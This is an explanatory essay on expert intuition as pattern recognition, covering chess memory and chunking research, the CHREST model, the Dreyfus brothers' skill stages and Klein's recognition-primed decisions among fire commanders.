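# Expert intuition as pattern recognition, and how metaphor helps people share it

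## What expert intuition is, and why it is hard to share

Expert intuition is the ability of people with long experience in a field to judge a situation within seconds, and to be right more often than chance, without being able to say how they did it. Psychologists have studied it in chess players, nurses, firefighters and physicists, among others. Almost everyone has an ordinary version of this ability, which is recognizing faces. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) estimates that people know about 5,000 faces on average, though individuals differ widely. A woman meeting her brother at a crowded station can find him at a glance. If she sends a friend instead, she can say that he is tall and dark with a narrow face, but the friend will probably still need a sign with his name on it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962)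 that any description we can give of a person will usually fit millions of others, yet we could immediately tell him from all of them.

The woman knows her brother's face about as well as anyone can know anything, even though she has trouble putting it into words. An experienced nurse who senses that a newborn is falling ill has much the same trouble explaining it to a junior colleague who sees nothing wrong. The trouble matters more for the nurse, because her colleague wants to learn to see the illness too, and the doctor on call wants a reason to order tests.

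### What counts as intuition

An intuition is a judgement that comes quickly, without awareness of the steps that led to it. It is an expert intuition when it rests on long experience in one domain and is right more often than chance. Some writers define all intuition as based on experience. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes an intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly in consciousness and has a rationale the person is unaware of. One of his examples is the sentence "I could not agree to you". A native speaker of English senses at once that it is wrong, often without being able to name the rule, while someone still learning the language cannot rely on that feeling. Experience in one field also does not carry over to another, so a professional tennis player may have superb intuitions about a forehand but poor ones about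 investing.

In *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), the psychologists and chess masters Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy distinguish intuition from insight, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. They use "intuition" for the rapid understanding that a person, typically an expert, has on facing a problem, as when a radiologist sees disease on a scan almost immediately. Insight is the sudden discovery of a solution after a long and fruitless search, such as when a mathematician struggles with a proof for a month and then finds it while crossing a park.

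Expert intuition differs from guessing in its track record. Both can be quick and hard to justify, and they may even feel the same. Adriaan de Groot, the Dutch psychologist who began the modern study of chess thinking in the 1940s, required that intuitions do better than chance. Gobet and Chassy, in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing* (2008), conclude from this that a novice's gut feelings are unlikely to qualify. Nobody can tell from a single hunch, however confident, whether it was expert intuition or luck. Telling them apart requires a series of judgements and an independent way of scoring them.

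Philosophers use the word "intuition" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes an intuition as a mental state in which a claim simply seems true, such as that a square cannot have five sides or that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. The entry mentions the nurse's sense that an infant has sepsis and the firefighter's sense of where a fire will go, but excludes them as a different kind of state. That seems right, because the nurse's feeling would be of little use if she had not already watched many infants, whereas people don't need years of experience to see that a square has four sides. The two uses are historically related. According to Gigerenzer, Descartes and Kant looked to intuition for certainty beyond mere experience, and the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, with his idea of unconscious inference, helped turn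 it into something fallible that people learn.

### Intuition as recognition

The best-known account of how expert intuition works comes from Herbert Simon, who spent much of his career building step-by-step models of human thinking. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagines an expert cook telling two friends about a new recipe. When one of them asks how long the dish should stay in the oven, she answers promptly and adds that she has no systematic rules for such things, only intuition and experience. Simon thinks she has stated the psychological theory of expertise rather well. Something in the situation serves as a cue, the cue gives her access to information in her memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition", he writes, "is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this view, the cook knows the oven time the same way the woman at the station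 finds her brother.

A cue is a feature of a situation that gives information about what is happening or will happen, such as the smell of butter starting to brown. A pattern is a set of cues in a familiar arrangement, which together give more information than each would alone. Pattern recognition is matching what a person perceives to something in memory, which brings back whatever the person associates with it. Simon compares the expert's memory to an indexed encyclopedia. A doctor notices certain symptoms, and a diagnosis comes to mind, or the knowledge that two further tests would settle the diagnosis. The diagnosis brings back the prognosis and the usual treatments.

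Expert intuition involves two kinds of memory. Long-term memory is the large, lasting store of what a person has learned, and short-term memory holds the little they have in mind at the moment. Simon reports that the contents of short-term memory last only about two seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. Gobet and Chassy put its limit for visual material at three or four items, and they assume that experts have no better short-term memory than beginners. Experts differ from beginners in the stock of patterns they hold in long-term memory, stored as units called chunks, and in how quickly they can retrieve them. Retrieving something as familiar as a common word takes around 300 milliseconds.

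This division of labour also suggests why the cook cannot explain her judgment. In Gobet and Chassy's model, people are conscious of what short-term memory holds but not of the recognition that put it there. The cook is aware of the thought "another ten minutes" but not of the comparison between this dish and several hundred earlier ones, because that comparison never passed through short-term memory. If it had, it would have taken far longer, since short-term memory holds only a few things at a time.

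Not everyone accepts Simon's "nothing more". De Groot held that intuition also combines familiar elements into solutions the person has never met before, which retrieval alone does not obviously explain. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who disagreed with Simon about most questions concerning the mind, denied that an expert's grasp of a situation is made of separable pieces. Gobet and Chassy point out that Dreyfus still agreed with Simon that intuition is fast and fluid, takes a great deal of practice, and has perception at its core, so their disagreement is about the mechanism. Other critics have argued that writers on expertise overstate how much of an expert's work is done by intuition rather than conscious thinking.

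### Five features

Gobet and Chassy found that most definitions of intuition include four features: rapid perception, no awareness of the process, emotion, and a grasp of the situation as a whole. They added de Groot's requirement of accuracy as a fifth.

The evidence that expert intuition is fast is clearest in chess, where tournament ratings give researchers an independent measure of skill. In an experiment by Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than one in twenty.

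Emotion also seems to play a part in expert intuition. Nurses often describe their intuitions as gut feelings, and studies of neurological patients indicate that people who lack normal emotional responses make worse intuitive decisions. Gobet and Chassy propose that patterns become associated with emotional responses over years of practice, so that a chess position containing a threat draws the player's attention to the danger. This mechanism is a conjecture, and is much less certain than the observation that experts report such feelings.

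Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, tested how accurately players grasp a position as a whole. They showed 56 chess positions, for five seconds each, to 63 strong players, some of them among the best in the world. After each position, the player rated who stood better on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. No single piece determines the answer, and five seconds is barely enough time to count the pieces. The researchers used a strong chess program's evaluation as the correct answer. World-class players missed it by 1.17 steps on average, and the weakest group, who were still candidate masters, by 1.58. Differences in rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in error between players.

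The positions were spread evenly over the seven verdicts, so the error of 1.17 steps compares with an average of about 2.3 for picking verdicts at random and about 1.7 for always answering "equal". The world-class players clearly beat both. The candidate masters, who would easily beat almost any amateur, did only a little better than always answering "equal". Errors were also larger on crowded boards than on simple ones (1.50 steps against 1.31), which Chassy and colleagues read as a sign that even an apparently instant view of the whole forms piece by piece.

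The accuracy requirement also combines two different standards. Gobet and Chassy say that intuitions must be correct "more often than not" and that they must be better than chance. With thirty-five legal moves on the board, a player whose first idea was the best move one time in three would do more than ten times better than chance but would still be wrong most of the time. "Better than chance" is the weaker standard and makes more sense in a definition, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should act on the intuition.

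### Knowledge without words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from Polanyi, who summarised the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (Polanyi, 1964) gives the rule by which cyclists stay upright: when they start to tip over, they steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who learned it by heart would still fall off. Tacit knowledge is therefore hard to share both because the skilled person cannot explain it and because even a correct explanation may do very little for a beginner. Polanyi notes that medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the reading is useless to them until they have learned to apply it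 at the bedside.

Recognition is fast because it skips conscious steps. An expert working alone may not need those steps, but a colleague needs them to check the judgement or learn to make it. If a nurse can say only that a baby looks wrong to her, the doctor can trust her or not but has no reasoning to examine, and a junior nurse has no steps to practise.

Institutions tend to handle this badly. Gigerenzer asked hundreds of executives at large international companies about their important professional decisions. They told him that many of these were ultimately gut decisions, but most of the executives would never admit this in public because they feared being blamed for an error they could not explain. Some hire consultants to supply reasons after the fact, which gives colleagues an explanation that had no part in the decision. Others drop the option they believe in and recommend a second-best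 one that is easier to defend.

Polanyi suggested that we can communicate such knowledge, "provided we are given adequate means for expressing ourselves". His example, in a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* that Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review* quotes, was the British police of his day, who helped witnesses build a likeness of a suspect from a file of 550 facial features. He conceded that the composite picture was only one clue among others, and that even a real photograph can fail. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about.

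Later methods did better by asking witnesses for less description. As *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* explains, one newer system shows witnesses grids of eighteen whole faces and does not require them to describe the face first. The witness picks the closest faces, and the program "breeds" new ones from them. *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?* reports a much higher identification rate than with the older systems. The witnesses' memories were presumably no better than before, but the new task suited what they knew.

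Most experts have no such machine. A nurse cannot show her junior eighteen slightly different newborns and ask which one is worrying. She has to use language, and when literal description is not enough, people often turn to comparison. Metaphor is describing or understanding one thing in terms of another. For example, a manager with a bad feeling about a project might tell her colleagues that it is running on fumes. The familiar domain a metaphor draws on is its source, here a car with an almost empty tank, and the thing it is used to understand is its target, here the project. Because her colleagues know about cars, they can work out that the project may look healthy from outside, that it could stop suddenly, and that it needs supplies more than repairs. She may be wrong about all of this, but they can now check how much money and goodwill the project has left, which they could not have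 thought to do from a bad feeling alone.

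## How experience is stored as chunks

If expert intuition is recognition, experts must have patterns stored in long-term memory that they can match to new situations. Most of what psychologists know about these patterns comes from chess, where a position has at most 32 pieces on 64 squares and researchers can count exactly how many pieces a player remembers.

### What a master sees in five seconds

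De Groot studied how chess players choose moves before he studied their memory. Between 1938 and 1943 he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1978) explains that he expected the masters to choose better moves and calculate further ahead. They chose better moves but did not calculate further ahead. They also considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, but the weaker players spent much of their time on bad moves that a master never looked at.

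So the masters' advantage seemed to come from how they saw the board, before they started calculating. De Groot tested this by showing players a position for a few seconds and asking them to set it up from memory about half a minute later. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) lists four of the people who tried one of these positions: Euwe, de Groot himself (a weak master), an expert and an average player. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares, but scores dropped sharply below master level.

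In the 1890s, the French psychologist Alfred Binet studied chess masters who played several games at once without seeing the boards. He concluded that a master can hold a position in mind only because it means something to him, and that this meaning depends on knowledge of the game. He had started from an idea similar to photographic memory, but gave it up after questioning the masters, whose mental images lacked most details of colour and form.

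To find out what this knowledge consists of, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, looked for the units in which players remember a board. William Chase was a psychologist and Simon's colleague at Carnegie Mellon University. The two studied a master (Hans Berliner), a Class A player (a strong club player), and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds before a partition hid it, then rebuilt as much as he could on an empty board. If he made a mistake, the experimenters cleared his board and let him look for another five seconds.

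After one look at a position from the middle of a real game, the master correctly placed about 16 of the 24 to 26 pieces, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. The master needed three or four looks to place every piece correctly, while the beginner once needed fourteen. The master's lead was much smaller in positions from late in a game, which had about half as many pieces. There the master placed eight correctly, the Class A player seven and the beginner four.

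Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces over the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. A better memory overall would have helped the master with any arrangement, so his advantage had to come from something found only in real positions.

Sixteen pieces is well short of de Groot's 23 or 24. Chase and Simon attributed the gap to their choice of positions. Several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of these. With nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, his score rose from 62 to 81 per cent, and the other two players also improved. He recognised four of the nine games, but remembered those positions hardly better than the other five (83 per cent against 79). Apparently he relied less on knowing the particular game than on smaller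 patterns that turn up in many games.

### Finding the edges of a chunk

Those smaller things are chunks, each of which the player recognises as one unit. Chase and Simon could not see where one chunk ended and the next began, so they inferred the boundaries from timing. In a second task, they filmed the same players copying a position that stayed in view, and assumed that each glance at it picked up one chunk. Pieces placed after a single glance rarely came more than two seconds apart, so they treated any longer pause as the start of a new chunk and applied the same rule to the memory task.

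As an independent check on whether the rule was arbitrary, they noted whether each piece attacked or defended the one placed just before it, or the reverse, whether the two stood side by side, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pieces placed in quick succession shared several of these relations far more often than expected by chance, while pieces separated by a long pause were related about as often as two picked at random. This held in both tasks.

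Most of the master's chunks were ordinary. Of the 77 he produced in 14 positions, 60 were chains of pawns, the usual arrangements around a castled king (one that has moved to safety, typically behind a row of pawns), or clusters of pieces of one colour.

If everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, a master should remember larger chunks than a beginner but no more of them. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces to the beginner's 2.4, but he also recalled nearly eight chunks per position to the beginner's five. To explain the extra chunks, Chase and Simon suggested that he might have grouped his chunks into something larger that their method missed, or filled gaps from his general knowledge of the game. Filling gaps this way is a real worry in such experiments, because De Groot had found that people can get more than 44 per cent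 of the pieces right without looking at the board, just by setting up the average position from master games.

### Random positions again

Strong chess players tend to remember random positions better than weak players do, although textbooks repeated for two decades that experts lose their whole advantage with random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. In 12 of them, the strongest group remembered more than the weakest. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 600 tries. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, in which the master placed about two pieces and the beginner about three.

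Stronger players' advantage in recalling random boards is small, which is why single experiments with a handful of players tended to miss it. Chess strength is measured on the Elo scale, where masters are rated about 2,200 or more. A player rated 400 points higher than another recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one.

This correction is consistent with the chunking account. Someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance, and the more patterns they know, the more they will find. When Gobet and Simon gave a computer model a larger store of chunks, its recall of random positions improved too. They could not rule out that masters also know the board itself better (masters are better at saying whether a named square is light or dark) or have tricks for remembering odd positions. Guessing seems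 an unlikely explanation, because the masters in their experiments put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. There is also little sign that masters have an exceptional general memory. In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik gave top masters a battery of psychological tests, and the masters did better than other people only when the material was related to chess.

### Fifty thousand patterns

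Chess writers often say that a master knows 50,000 patterns, an estimate that comes from work by Simon and Kevin Gilmartin. They wrote a program that stored chess patterns and used them to recall positions. The program remembered less than a master does, so they calculated how many more patterns it would need to catch up. Gobet, in *Chunks*, describes the method as combining computer simulation with mathematical extrapolation. According to *Expert Chess Memory*, the result was a range from 10,000 to 100,000, which later writers often reduced to 50,000. A college-educated person knows roughly 50,000 words.

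The range is so wide partly because recall rises slowly as the number of chunks grows. In a later simulation by Gobet and Simon, the percentage of pieces recalled rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling added the same few percentage points. A small error in measuring a master's recall therefore produces a large error in the estimated number of chunks he knows.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 chunks was far too many. A player would need half as many if a single chunk could represent the same arrangement in white and in black, and fewer still if it could represent that arrangement anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested whether chunks ignore location by showing 25 players positions in mirror image. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence but puts most chunks on squares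 where they seldom occur. If chunks ignored location, players should have remembered these boards as well as any others.

Chess players recalled fewer pieces when left and right were reversed on the board. Masters recalled 77 per cent of the pieces in the original positions and 63 per cent in the reversed ones, while Class A players recalled 35 and 28 per cent. None of the players seems to have worked out what was different about the boards. The reversal lowered the players' recall by about ten percentage points on average, and lowered recall by about eleven points in a program whose chunks were tied to particular squares. It makes sense for players to store locations, because the same small group of pieces can do very different things in different places. With no other pieces on the board, a bishop next to a pawn may control nine squares near the centre but only one at the edge.

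Gobet and Simon conclude that players store both the location and the colour of the pieces, and that 50,000 chunks is not an excessive estimate. Their evidence is good for location but weak for colour. Swapping the colours made no reliable difference to the players' scores. It lowered the program's score by only about two points, even though the program's chunks specified colour, so the experiment could hardly have detected the effect. Holding may still be right that one chunk can serve for both colours. A master would then need perhaps 25,000 patterns, which is still within Simon and Gilmartin's range.

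### How CHREST recognises a position

Saying that players recognise chunks doesn't fully explain how they find the right one among 50,000 in a fraction of a second. Gobet and Simon's explanation is a computer program called CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures). Gobet and Chassy describe it in enough detail to follow a single look at a board.

A simulated eye first lands on a square and takes in everything up to two squares away in each direction, 25 squares at most. This produces a list of pieces and their locations, which the program sorts through a branching network of tests in its long-term memory. One test might check for a white pawn on a certain square, and the result determines which test comes next. The path ends at a node, and the information stored there is the chunk.

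Next, the program puts a pointer to the chunk in short-term memory, which has room for three pointers. A pointer gives only the chunk's address in long-term memory, so a chunk of ten pieces takes up no more room than a chunk of two. When a fourth pointer arrives, the oldest drops out, but the pointer to the largest chunk stays until the program finds a larger one. The program also unpacks the chunk into what Gobet and Chassy call the mind's eye, a short-lived picture of the board in which it can trace where pieces might move.

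The chunks already found then help to direct the eye's next move. If the network has a branch below the largest chunk for one more piece, the eye goes to the square where that piece should be. Finding it there leads to a larger chunk. If there is no such branch, the eye goes to a conspicuous piece or to a part of the board it has not visited, which is mostly what novices' eyes do. The simulated eye rests on a square for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for the eyes of human masters. This loop also suggests that experts notice the important features of a scene so early because they have learned where to look.

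CHREST acquires its chunks by scanning thousands of positions from master games, and it learns from them in two ways. Suppose it sorts a king with three pawns and a knight in front of it to a node that contains only the king and the pawns. The node matches the position except for the missing knight, so the program adds the knight to it. Gobet and Chassy call this familiarisation, and it takes two seconds of simulated time. If instead one of the pawns on the board stands a square further forward than in the stored chunk, the two patterns conflict, and the program creates a new node below the old one, with a test that tells them apart. This is called discrimination, and it takes eight seconds of simulated time.

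According to *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, these times come from tests of EPAM, an older theory of learning that Simon and Edward Feigenbaum had applied to how people memorise verbal material, and were not chosen to fit the chess results. CHREST also improves on Simon and Gilmartin's program in that nobody has to choose its chunks.

### What 111 hours leaves out

If a master has 50,000 chunks and each takes eight seconds to create, the total would be 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours. Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice and study, so creating the chunks would account for only about one per cent of that time.

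Part of the difference is the time needed to add content to each new node. If a node takes five further additions of two seconds each, the total rises to 250 hours. The calculation also assumes that the player meets a useful new pattern every eight seconds and never forgets one, but real players spend most of their time looking at things they already know or waiting for an opponent to move. They also have to learn what each pattern is good for, because a chunk with no move, plan or warning attached would help in a memory experiment but not in a game.

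The largest omission is probably templates, which are large chunks with a fixed core and open slots. Gobet and Simon suppose that a template takes hours to learn and that a master has several thousand. At two hours each, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours. Both numbers are guesses, but they suggest that more learning time goes into building large structures than into collecting small patterns.

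### Templates and Holding's objections

Templates are largely a response to two further criticisms Holding made of Chase and Simon's theory. He thought the chunks were too small, since two or three pawns in a row tell a player little about a position and are unlikely to suggest what to do. He also thought the theory made storage too slow to explain how much players retain from a brief look. In the theory, storing a new chunk takes eight seconds, so a player couldn't store even one during a five-second look.

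The core of a template contains about a dozen pieces, typically from a position reached through a common opening. Its slots hold whatever varies from game to game. CHREST creates slots when a chunk has at least five elements and at least three of the nodes below it have something in common. If a white pawn appears in three of those nodes, on three different squares, the program makes a slot for "white pawn" with those squares as possible values. Filling a slot takes 250 milliseconds, compared with 8 seconds for a new chunk. A player who recognises the type of position can therefore record the details of this particular one almost as fast as the eye moves.

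Gobet and Chassy describe a program that simulates a chess master with 100,000 chunks in memory as it studies a board with 24 pieces for five seconds. After a quarter of a second, the program recognises a template, a common arrangement of black pieces around a castled king, though three of the template's pieces are in the wrong place for this board. Over the next second and a half, it fills the template's slots with a bishop, a queen, two knights and a pawn, among other things. By the end, it can place 21 of the 24 pieces correctly, about as many as strong masters do and far more than it could without the slots. It also places three more pieces on the wrong squares.

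There is also some evidence from people. When Gobet and Simon's masters rebuilt positions from memory, they used only about four chunks per position, and the largest averaged about ten pieces. Four chunks is much closer to what a small short-term memory should allow than the eight small chunks of Chase and Simon's master. The evidence for another prediction is weaker. Templates should be harder to recognise on mirrored boards, so the largest chunks there should be smaller. They were, at about seven pieces against seven and a half, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

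Holding also argued that recognition applies only to the position in front of the player, and so cannot explain how players think ahead. This objection was weaker, because Chase and Simon had already said that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine.

Templates are only one possible answer to the problem of slow storage. Gobet's *Expert Memory* compares four theories, including Holding's and the long-term working memory theory of Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, in which practice teaches experts to store new information quickly in long-term memory. Recall of random and distorted positions is among the results that best distinguish the four. Gobet co-invented template theory, so the comparison is not neutral, though the theory has the advantage of a working program that others can run and check.

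### Feelings attached to patterns

CHREST does not include emotions, so it does not explain the gut feelings that experts report. Gobet and Chassy conjecture that patterns acquire emotional responses over years of practice through Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two groups of nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. A chess player who repeatedly suffers after a certain arrangement of pieces appears near his king would come to feel uneasy on seeing it. Retrieving that chunk later would trigger the unease, perhaps along with responses attached to other chunks, and a further process would determine which response takes priority. That response would produce the bodily feeling and also guide the player's attention and choice of move. With more experience, combinations of chunks might acquire their own responses.

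Neuroscientists have found links between stored representations of objects and the brain's coding of reward, which supports parts of this proposal, but Gobet and Chassy have not built it into the program. The proposal would explain why a feeling can arise together with a judgement, or even seem to be the judgement. It would also mean two equally knowledgeable experts could feel differently about the same case because they had different histories with it.

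### The Dreyfus brothers' alternative

Hubert Dreyfus's objection to separable pieces is part of a theory of skill he developed with his brother Stuart. In their view, beginners break a situation into parts but gradually stop doing so as they gain skill, so an expert chess player stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole".

They described five stages on the way there. A novice learns facts and rules that take no account of circumstances. An advanced beginner, after much practical experience, starts to use features that depend on the situation. A competent person organises actions into plans, but still does so consciously. A proficient person sees intuitively what is going on, then has to think about what to do. An expert decides what to do intuitively as well. The brothers wrote that in routine situations experts "do what normally works". Patricia Benner's application of these stages to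 nursing has been very influential, and Gobet and Chassy grant that it captures the change from slow, hesitant work to fluent work. It also gives emotion a serious role, which is rare in research on expertise.

The stages are hard to establish. Benner and her colleagues assigned nurses to them by years of experience and supervisors' opinions, and neither is a reliable guide to expertise. People can also be fluent in one part of their field and clumsy in another, as Benner repeatedly says. If this means the stages describe particular performances rather than people, it makes little sense to ask how long a nurse takes to reach one, and the theory explains much less than it seemed to.

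Another difficulty is that the Dreyfus brothers expect abstract thinking to decline as people become experts, but in physics the opposite happens. Experts solve problems using deep principles, while novices rely on concrete surface details. Some of the skills on Benner's own list, such as giving the reasons for a procedure, also require explicit knowledge.

The Dreyfus brothers supported their view with an informal experiment in which an international chess master had to add up dictated numbers while he played. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which they took to show that he could play well without conscious analysis. Gobet and Chassy reply that in controlled experiments with more players, such distractions made players choose considerably worse moves. They also point to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by calculation,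 although Hubert Dreyfus had argued that analytic programs could not reach expert level in such games. Deep Blue's win refutes his claim about programs but is weak evidence about how people play, since a human master might still see a position as a whole even if a machine can win without doing so.

Random boards are a better argument because they contain no familiar whole, yet strong players still remember slightly more of them than weaker players do. This is easy to explain if players recognise small parts. The Dreyfus brothers also never settled on a mechanism. They first suggested that the brain might work like a hologram, then turned to artificial neural networks, and Hubert Dreyfus later expressed doubts about those too. Without a mechanism, it is hard to predict how much an expert should remember after one second or ten, so the theory is hard to disprove.

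### Testing wholes against parts

Chassy and colleagues' experiment with five-second judgements was partly an attempt to find such a test. Both sides expect stronger players to grasp a position better at a glance, so the main result does not separate the theories. The researchers therefore also compared simple positions, with 16 pieces on average, and complex ones, with 25. They reasoned that the number of pieces should make no difference if experts never pick out components. But if experts build their view of the board from chunks, a position with more pieces should take longer to build, and five seconds will more often be too short. Players did make larger errors on the complex positions.

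The result fits their theory but does not rule out the Dreyfus view. A defender of that view could say that crowded boards vary more, so players have seen similar ones less often and would find them less familiar even as unanalysed wholes. The scoring is also a problem, because the correct answers came from a chess program that calculates the consequences of moves. The complex positions allowed about 40 legal moves on average and the simple ones about 29. A player who took in every piece at once but had no time to calculate would probably still disagree with the program more often on a crowded board.

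A third finding has a similar weakness. Players made larger errors when one side was far ahead, and Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts store few patterns for hopeless positions because players usually resign before the end. But anyone who guesses near the middle of a seven-step scale when unsure will make the largest errors at its ends, where one side is far ahead, whatever patterns they have stored.

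Varying the viewing time would be more informative. If players assemble the position from parts, the difference between simple and crowded boards should shrink as they get more time to look. Researchers have already varied viewing time from one second to sixty in memory experiments. Masters' recall of real positions improves rapidly after the first second, and CHREST reproduces the improvement by finding more chunks and filling more slots.

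What masters overlook may be the best evidence for chunks. The most important fact about the 24-piece position in Gobet and Chassy's example is a threat of immediate checkmate. The pieces that make the threat are spread across the board, and no single chunk includes both the attacking queen and the king. When De Groot and Gobet had shown the position to four human masters for five seconds, only one saw the threat. Masters reliably notice a threat when the attacker and its target are close together or when one of them is conspicuous. If they took in the whole board at once, they should not need the two pieces to be close.

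## How recognition becomes a decision, and what deliberation adds

A chess master who recognises a position still has to choose a move, and a fire officer who recognises a kind of fire still has to decide where to send the crew. Chunks and templates can bring a suitable action to mind, and the expert can then take it at once or deliberate first, thinking more slowly and consciously about, for example, what the action would lead to. Psychologists have studied how experts combine recognition and deliberation mainly by interviewing people who make urgent decisions for a living, and by giving strong chess players less time to think.

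### Fire commanders who made no decisions

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began studying fire commanders for the US Army, which wanted to know how people decide under extreme time pressure. The standard theories described people listing their options, scoring each on several criteria and picking the one with the highest total. Klein's team doubted that anyone could do this at a fire. They expected commanders to compare only two options, and thought this was a radical idea. But the first fire chief Klein interviewed said he didn't make decisions at all, according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, a guide by ShadowBox Training, which trains people for high-stakes work. He said he just followed protocol, but when Klein asked to see it, he admitted that it wasn't written down.

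Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, give a full account of a study they had first presented two years earlier. They interviewed 26 officers who had 12 to 37 years of experience, with an average of 23. Each officer chose a challenging or unusual incident. In most cases, the officer had been the first commander in charge at the scene. During an interview of about two hours, the officer told the story from beginning to end, went back over it with the interviewers to build a timeline, and answered questions about what he or she had noticed, known and considered at each point. The team collected 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

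They then divided the incidents into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers rarely saw these moments as choices, so the interviewers often had to ask what a foolish novice might have done instead, and sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves. They counted a moment as a decision point if they could find two options, even if the officer had thought of only one.

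At 127 of the 156 decision points (81 per cent), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation, which the team called a prototype, and did what usually works in it. Officers reasoned from a particular past fire in only three of the 127 cases, fewer than the team had expected. In one of the three, a chief saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen into the street, and had the crowd moved back. Most officers had seen so many house fires that individual ones no longer stood out in memory.

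At 138 of the 156 decision points, or 88 per cent, the officer did not consciously compare options, though at 11 of these the officer had to invent a way of doing something. The officer consciously compared options at the remaining 18. (Klein and colleagues elsewhere give 16 comparisons rather than 18, which hardly changes the share.) The comparisons were simple. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because it was safer. Another, worried about a gas leak, decided not to break into an empty house because he knew the public already thought firefighters enjoyed using axes.

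Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station. One of its huge tanks had ruptured in midwinter, with a wind chill of minus 40, and the flames rose more than 50 feet. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none had seen anything like it. They argued for two days and achieved little, then spent the third day just planning. It took a week to contain the fire, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of this size and immediately saw what to do.

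ShadowBox Training leaves out the pumping station fire and reports that commanders relied on recognition at 117 of 134 decision points, or 87 per cent. Leaving it out is reasonable for studying how experts act in familiar situations, but the fire may be the most informative case in the study because experienced officers suddenly had no patterns to rely on. They listed options and argued about their advantages, as the standard theories describe, but did so slowly and badly.

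### From recognition to action

Klein and colleagues based the recognition-primed decision model on their findings. In this model, a person takes the first plausible action that recognition brings to mind. If they have any doubt, they first test the action by imagining what would happen.

The commander first matches the scene to a familiar type of situation. The match brings to mind cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, realistic goals, and a typical action. If events contradict those expectations, the commander looks for more information and reconsiders what type of situation this is. If events fit them, the commander considers the typical action. Often the match is so close that the commander has nothing to examine and gives the order at once.

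When something about the case is unusual, the commander uses mental simulation, which means imagining carrying out the action and looking for where it would go wrong. If the action works in imagination, the commander goes ahead with it, and if it nearly works, the commander can change it. If no change makes it work, the commander drops it and considers the next action associated with that type of situation. Because the commander examines options one at a time, one is always ready if time runs out.

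Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually settle for an option that is good enough, since finding the best one takes more work than they can do. Klein and colleagues point out that he did not explain how people find a good enough option without first generating many bad ones. In their model, experienced people can do this through recognition because their first idea is usually workable.

One fire in the study illustrates the model over several minutes. In December 1981, someone reported a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. The captain suspected burning trash. When he arrived he saw no smoke at the windows, which was consistent with a small fire, so he went to find it and never considered evacuating the building. In the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute, a thin metal duct surrounded by wood. This type of fire was also familiar, and firefighters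 typically attack it from above. He assumed the caller had noticed the fire early, so he expected to stop it from the second floor.

The expectation soon proved wrong. The captain hadn't told his first crew which floor he meant, so they went to the first floor, and they reported that the fire had already passed them. A second crew found the same on the second floor, and the third floor was burning too. From the front of the building, the captain saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He pictured how the fire must have shot up the chute, hit the top and spread along the corridor towards him. This was now a different type of situation, in which the goal was to get people out. He called for more crews and had them protect the front stairs, which had hardly mattered to him a minute earlier. They evacuated about twenty people and contained the fire in about an hour.

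The captain never weighed one plan against another. He changed his plan when he revised his judgment of what kind of fire it was. The case also shows the harm a wrong match can do, since an assumption about when the fire had started led him to send hoses to one floor after another.

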